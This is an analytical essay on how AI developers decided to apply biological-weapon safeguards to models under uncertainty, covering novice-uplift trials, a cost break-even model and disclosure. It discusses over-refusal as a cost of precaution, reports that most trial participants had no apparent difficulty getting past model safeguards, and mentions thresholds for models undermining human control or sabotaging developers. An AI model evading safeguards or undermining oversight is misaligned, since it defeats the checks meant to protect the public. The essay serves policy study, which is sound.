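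Participants who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others, partly because they had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus. If success on each task had been unrelated to success on the others, only about 1% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks, rather than 6.6%. The estimate for one task therefore can't be cubed to conclude that models nearly triple a novice's chance of finishing all three.

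The interval for the effect of AI models on a typical task runs from about a quarter fewer successes among novices to more than twice as many. Under the statistical model, the probability of at least some benefit is about 85%, so the trial's results suggest uplift but do not establish it.

The interval is more useful for ruling out very large effects. The trial would be good evidence that models of mid-2025 fell short if "meaningful" in OpenAI's definition, or "significantly" in Google's, meant a fivefold improvement, but it could not settle the matter if a 1.5-fold improvement were enough. Neither company has published such a figure, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether a model had crossed either threshold even with a much larger trial.

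Hong and colleagues also tracked how far participants got before they stopped. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of assembling DNA. Partial progress matters because an attacker could continue beyond eight weeks. However, people who get further do not necessarily finish, and in the DNA task the model group's early lead did not produce more successes.

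### How closely the trial matches the two thresholds

The participants were much like the novices in OpenAI's definition, and half of them came from biological fields. The comparison group was also suitable, because it had the web but no language models, which is close to both companies' baselines.

The participants are harder to compare with Google's "low-resourced actor", because they had a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain anything. They also performed the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and Hong and colleagues had simplified the DNA task. The virus was an easier target than a dangerous one might be. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that biologists generally consider this virus simpler to build than influenza.

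These simplifications probably made success more likely than it would be in a real attack, but the trial could still overstate or understate uplift. Models might help more with planning and finding suppliers, which the trial left out, than with handling cells. The trial provides no evidence about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which Google's threshold also covers.

A determined attacker might get more out of the models than these participants did. The participants had four hours of training in using language models and could not study the tasks outside the sessions. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. However, people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so practice alone may not have made much difference.

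The experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI had worried about resourceful, persistent novices, and a model could help a few such people greatly while barely changing the group's average success rate. Hong and colleagues looked for participants who benefited more than others and found none, but they could check only the cell-growing task because too few people completed the harder ones.

### Much larger gains at a computer

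In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported large gains for novices who used language models on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The team, mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests. Some worked with the internet alone, and others also had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

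Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The effect is still large, and the interval is entirely above 1, the value that would mean no benefit.

Novices with models scored 27.7% on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts using the internet. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They did no better than the other novices on a long virology problem, but the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for it. This suggests that much of the models' value lay in finding and assembling information, which SecureBio had also found to be ChatGPT agent's greatest strength.

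The study has its own weaknesses. Only ten people answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, switching between working with and without models, and a few found some of the published questions online. Zhang and colleagues also argue that safeguards barely hindered the participants, because 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weak evidence, since people may not mention a refusal, and harmless-looking questions may never trigger one.

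### Why good answers did not become finished experiments

On a written test, a novice can copy a model's answer without understanding it. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some participants would have done better by accepting the model's answers. In a laboratory, the novice has to act on the answer, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice.

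Part of that work depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

But the models' advice was also often wrong, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reported this finding from an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations. In one example, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

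This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. If bad advice was holding novices back, and not just poor manual skill, uplift could rise as models improve, especially in assembling DNA, where few people in either group succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that the advice improved, but not that novices would succeed with it.

### What the evidence means for ChatGPT agent and Deep Think

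This evidence does not establish whether ChatGPT agent had reached High or Deep Think had reached the CCL. Hong and colleagues do not list either model among those participants could use, and Zhang and colleagues do not name either among their main models. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High, was available for only about the last 12 sessions of the laboratory trial. Participants could switch freely between models, so the results cannot isolate GPT-5's effect.

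The laboratory trial provides stronger evidence about o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than about ChatGPT agent and Deep Think. It modestly supports the companies' earlier decisions to place o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro below their thresholds. The evidence may also apply in part to ChatGPT agent, because SecureBio had found it similar to o3 except where searching helped. There is less reason to apply it to Deep Think, which had given more detailed answers than earlier Gemini models. The trial is consistent with Google DeepMind's statement in November 2025 that Deep Think had not met the CCL, but it can't establish this because nobody in the trial is known to have used Deep Think.

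The trial's result gives reason to be wary of the expert estimates that both companies relied on. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 forecasters made before they knew the result. The typical forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with typical forecasts of 30% and 40%. The experts who assessed ChatGPT agent and Deep Think were answering different questions, but they may have made a similar error.

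The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but the trial did not rule out the uplift they predicted, which was a little more than a doubling, from 12% to 27%. This may be why the result changed their view of the danger only slightly. After learning it, the typical forecaster lowered their estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage.

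A similar adjustment seems right for the companies' decisions. The trial makes it less likely that either model had crossed its threshold. But both companies had claimed only that they could not rule out a dangerous capability, and a company that had seen the trial's results in July 2025 could still have said so.

### Newer models and the timing of trials

By early November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the model group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, but they made that forecast before the analysis of the conversations came out.

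OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, interpret raw experimental data. The tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than questions about polished figures from scientific papers, but they don't measure what a novice could do with an agent's help.

Trials with people are slow. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they could not have obtained such evidence before either 2025 launch. Righetti argues that they should therefore build and test safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

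He also suggests running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, which excludes open models such as gpt-oss.

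## The two evidentiary standards compared

Trials with novices take longer than a launch schedule allows, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had to act on weaker evidence. Google DeepMind's finding was more specific, because its experts thought Deep Think gave substantial uplift in parts of an attack. OpenAI had seen a small improvement in ChatGPT agent and relied on its belief that earlier models were already close to its High capability threshold.

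| | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered action | A small gain over models that OpenAI already considered close to the threshold | An alert, based mainly on expert red-teaming and the model's general capabilities |
| Claim about the threshold | No "definitive evidence" that the model meets it | "Cannot rule out" that the model has reached it |
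| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Harm described | Novices create known biological or chemical threats | Low-resourced actors become much more able to cause a mass casualty event |
| Who decided | SAG recommended High; the chief executive or a delegate had the final say | The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case and made the release decision |
| What the company withheld | The full Safeguards Report and the scores that would indicate High | The threat models, the experts' estimates and the safety case |
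| What would end the precaution | OpenAI did not say | Further study would settle whether the model had reached the CCL, but the company did not say it would then lift the safeguards |

OpenAI therefore acted on weaker evidence about the model itself, and its decision had greater consequences under its rules than an alert had under Google DeepMind's.

This doesn't necessarily make OpenAI more cautious. Its framework had no status between High and not High, so OpenAI could not have issued a milder warning. Both companies had also recently placed a similar model below the threshold on similar evidence, OpenAI with o3 in April and Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June.

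### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The two companies' best-known sentences sound alike but make different claims. Suppose p is the probability that a model has crossed its threshold.

- **"We have no definitive evidence that it has."** This means only that p is not close to 100%. It is true of a pocket calculator, so it gives no reason to add safeguards.
- **"We cannot rule out that it has."** This means that p is not close to zero. It is a reason for caution, but it would also be true of a model that had almost certainly crossed.
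- **"It has."** This means that p is close to 100%, and it is the only one of the three that amounts to confirmation.

The first two claims are compatible, and both companies in effect made both, so their positions were closer than the quoted sentences suggest. OpenAI stated the first and separately explained that it was being cautious because small gains could push a model that was "on the cusp" over the threshold. Google DeepMind stated the second and added that more study was needed.

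"Cannot rule out" is also vague, because it depends on how small a probability a company is willing to ignore. In the same model card, Google DeepMind gave a rough likelihood for another threshold, which concerned whether Deep Think could substantially speed up AI research. It answered "Likely no" and wrote that the model was "highly likely" to lack the necessary capability. It gave no comparable indication for CBRN, so readers cannot tell whether it thought there was a remote chance or an even chance that the model had crossed that threshold.

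The Google DeepMind framework includes "cannot rule out" in the definition of one of its thresholds. A model reaches the first level for deceptive alignment when its abilities are such that, without extra mitigations, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". If the company can't rule out that danger, the model is at the threshold. The CBRN threshold depends on what someone can actually do with the model, so being unable to rule out that capability does not establish whether the model has reached the threshold.

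### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic had already made a similar decision when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. The company said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but "could not rule out the need".

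Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tests that stand in for CBRN work, and some outside red-teamers said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. But Anthropic had already decided, after releasing 3.7 Sonnet, to protect its next most advanced model in this way even if it had not yet determined that the protections were necessary. It wanted to be ready before it needed them and to begin improving them early, much as OpenAI later said it was treating GPT-5 as High to ensure "organizational readiness".

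Anthropic's policy had a rule for uncertain cases that the other two lacked. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company must apply stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic must therefore show that a model is safe enough before relying on ordinary protections. Yet the same announcement described the decision to apply stronger protections to Opus 4 as a proactive step that the policy "allows". If Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, the rule seems to have required that step.

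Anthropic also said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. This gave outsiders a specific question to ask later, which they did not have for ChatGPT agent or Deep Think.

The rule did not cover Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same family, because Anthropic found that it had improved only modestly and did not approach the level that would cause concern.

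One practical reason Anthropic gave for acting early was that, as models approach a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status". A company that waits for confirmation will therefore be slowest to act when its models are most likely to need safeguards.

### When acting before confirmation makes sense

A company can say that it doesn't know whether a model is dangerous and still apply safeguards as if it were, without contradicting itself. Hospitals similarly isolate patients with suspected tuberculosis before the lab results arrive. That decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on how likely the disease is.

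For a model, the calculation is the one that explained the difference between GPT-5 and gpt-oss, with p as the probability of a crossing and C as the cost of the precautions. The harm prevented now splits into two quantities, because a company can be wrong about either:

- L is the expected loss if the model is over the threshold and the company releases it without safeguards.
- r is the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent.

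The safeguards are worthwhile when p × r × L > C, so the break-even probability is C / (r × L).

Suppose, for illustration, that C is $20 million, L is $1 billion and r is 0.8. The safeguards would then prevent $800 million of expected loss if the model were over the threshold, so the break-even probability is 20/800, or 2.5%.

L is an average that includes all the cases in which nobody attempts an attack or every attempt fails, so it can be much smaller than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. For example, a 0.5% chance of a $200 billion disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion.

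At the break-even point, 39 of every 40 models that a company protected would turn out to be below the threshold. The policy would still be justified, because the benefit of protecting the fortieth would make up for the unneeded safeguards on the others. So Google DeepMind's later conclusion that Deep Think had not reached the CCL does not show that the August safeguards were a mistake.

The break-even probability depends heavily on L, the hardest quantity to estimate. It would fall to 0.25% if L were $10 billion and rise to 25% if L were $100 million. If L were below $25 million, the safeguards would not be worth their cost even for a model that had certainly crossed the threshold.

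The break-even probability can also change without any change in the model. OpenAI expected to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. If reuse cut the cost of protecting the next model from $20 million to $5 million, the break-even probability would fall from 2.5% to about 0.6%. OpenAI could therefore have been consistent in requiring safeguards for the agent in July but not for o3 in April, even if it thought the two were almost equally likely to have crossed the capability threshold. However, it didn't give cost as a reason.

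### Whether outsiders can check the decision

Neither company stated in its 2025 card how likely it thought its model was to have crossed the capability threshold, or how likely a crossing would have to be to justify action. Outsiders therefore can't check whether either company applied its standard correctly or would apply the same one to its next model.

The companies could reply that any number would be a guess, and could cite the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) on how hard it is to estimate future risks. A figure such as 12% could also seem more precise than it is, because experts disagree even about how often an attack would succeed without AI.

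This is a good argument against publishing a single precise number, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. A company could give a range, or say whether it considers a crossing unlikely, about as likely as not, or probable. It could also publish in advance which results would lead it to each conclusion. OpenAI told METR that it had recorded such thresholds for biology, so it could have published at least those.

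The missing probability matters more when a company uses its private judgement to clear a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, than when it uses the same judgement to err towards caution. An unnecessary precaution would probably only waste some money and make the model wrongly refuse some requests. Outsiders should therefore ask for more evidence when a company says a model is below a threshold than when it says the model might be above one.

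Another solution is to make precautions depend less on whether a developer concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Although it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its users or developers. It had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

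That threshold has nothing to do with biology, but a company could use the same method for its biological safeguards. It could promise to apply them to every model that matches or beats a named earlier one on a fixed set of tests. Outsiders could check this more easily than a judgement about what novices might achieve. But general capability is only a rough guide to biological risk, so the rule would sometimes apply safeguards to models that didn't need them.

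### What the labels still tell readers

If a company labels a model High without establishing that it has High capability, the label may become much less informative. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* was "slightly confused" about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

The safeguards can be the same under either standard, but what the label reveals differs greatly. If a company labels every model with at least a 2.5% probability of having crossed the threshold, readers can infer only that the probability is between 2.5% and 100%. A policymaker who took the label as a finding that the model had crossed it could greatly overestimate what the model can do. Someone who later learned that the model was below the threshold might take the next warning less seriously.

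A company might also welcome the label as publicity, because a model that could help build a weapon sounds impressive. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company's modelling suggested that someone might use the model to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". TIME also reported that Anthropic wasn't entirely certain the model posed severe risks of this kind, but readers are likely to remember the example better than the caveat.

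Publicity alone is a poor explanation for these decisions. A company that wanted only attention could have claimed that its model might have this capability without building monitors, refusing more of its customers' requests or paying outside testers to attack its defences. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also stated their doubts in the same documents as the warnings. But once a company has built the safeguards, applying the label to another model takes less additional work, so the label is weaker evidence of sincere concern when applied to the fifth model than to the first.

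A company can avoid most of the confusion by reporting its finding separately from its decision. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind stated in one table that it needed more evaluation and that it had already put mitigations in place. OpenAI had only the label "High" to report both its finding and its decision.

### The burden on legitimate science

Precaution also harms people who were never a threat, such as vaccine researchers who can't get detailed answers, and their loss belongs in C. If lost research added $60 million to the $20 million in the example, the break-even probability would rise from 2.5% to 10%. Precaution can still be justified, but a company needs better grounds for safeguards that block a lot of legitimate work than for more precise ones. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind published enough about wrongly blocked work to estimate this part of C.

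Companies can reduce the burden by narrowing what they block. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 measures at long, connected series of requests that could guide someone through making a weapon. It did not try to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, though its filters might sometimes do so. In its longer report, Anthropic accepted that some false alarms were inevitable and expected only a moderate increase in computing costs.

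Anthropic had also developed a way to exempt vetted organisations from some of its filters by the time it released Opus 4, whereas OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without such an exemption.

The burden lasts as long as the safeguards do, so it matters that neither company said what would lead it to remove them. If new evidence lowered p below the break-even point, the reasoning that justified the safeguards would also justify relaxing them. Google DeepMind reached a reassuring conclusion about Deep Think but kept its CBRN safeguards on later models. That can be reasonable, since newer models may be more capable and the safeguards already exist. It could also let a temporary precaution become permanent without anyone reassessing the burden.

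### Why the companies still released the models

A critic might ask why the companies released the models at all if the danger was serious enough to require special safeguards. The break-even calculation does not answer this question, because it compares releasing the models with safeguards only to releasing them without safeguards, and not to waiting.

In the example, if safeguards prevent 80% of the loss, the remaining expected loss, p × (1 − r) × L, is $5 million when p is 2.5% and $100 million when p is 50%. Releasing the model with safeguards is better than holding it back only if its benefits exceed this remaining loss plus the $20 million cost of the safeguards, a total of $25 million in the first case and $120 million in the second.

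A widely used product could plausibly be worth more than either figure, so releasing a model that might be over the threshold isn't inherently inconsistent. But the case for release depends on r, the share of the loss that the safeguards prevent, and companies can be wrong about that too. If r were only 40%, the remaining loss at a p of 50% would be $300 million instead of $100 million.

Both companies were less cautious about their safeguards than about capability. They assumed the worse case when they were unsure what a model could do, but they accepted that their safeguards were good enough without being sure of that either. A consistently cautious company would assume that its models are somewhat more capable than its tests indicate and its safeguards somewhat less effective.

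OpenAI gave the public a better basis for judging r, because it published test results for its safeguards and Google DeepMind did not. But Google DeepMind's limits on who could use Deep Think, and how often, reduced the possible loss without depending on the filters.

The company deciding whether to release a model also has a conflict of interest, because it and its users receive most of the benefits, while an attack would mainly harm other people. A company that counted only its own gains and losses would release models too readily, even if it estimated p and r correctly. Both frameworks provide for internal review of the decision, but neither gives an outside body the power to stop a release.

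### When other developers do less

Both companies kept the right to relax their measures in response to what other developers do. There is some logic to this, because safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If half the attackers blocked by one company could get that help from a rival without safeguards, the company's safeguards would prevent 40% of the loss instead of 80%, and the break-even probability would double to 5%.

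OpenAI tightened its safeguards in July 2025 when it only suspected that its model had biological-weapons capability, but it would have to rigorously confirm that a rival had released a model without such safeguards before loosening them. A precautionary approach requires stronger evidence for loosening safeguards than for tightening them.

Google DeepMind gave itself more freedom. It may adjust its recommended security levels if a model is not meaningfully different from widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", or if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

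In August 2025, Google DeepMind added safeguards to Deep Think without any evidence that a model had contributed to an attack. Under the condition about demonstrated harm, a lack of such evidence could instead help justify weaker security, even though attackers may need months or years to turn a model's help into a weapon.

If every developer reasoned this way, each one that did less would give the others a reason to do less too. Google DeepMind recognised this problem, calling the safety of advanced AI "a global public good" and warning that some mitigations lose much of their value unless developers apply them broadly. Teran likewise thought the challenge after ChatGPT agent was to make this level of care standard practice across industry and academia.

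Neither company relied on these clauses for its 2025 model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all introduced stricter protections between May and August, so none of them could cite the other two as a reason to do less. Developers of open-weight models are more likely to create pressure to do less, because most safeguards stop working once they publish the weights.
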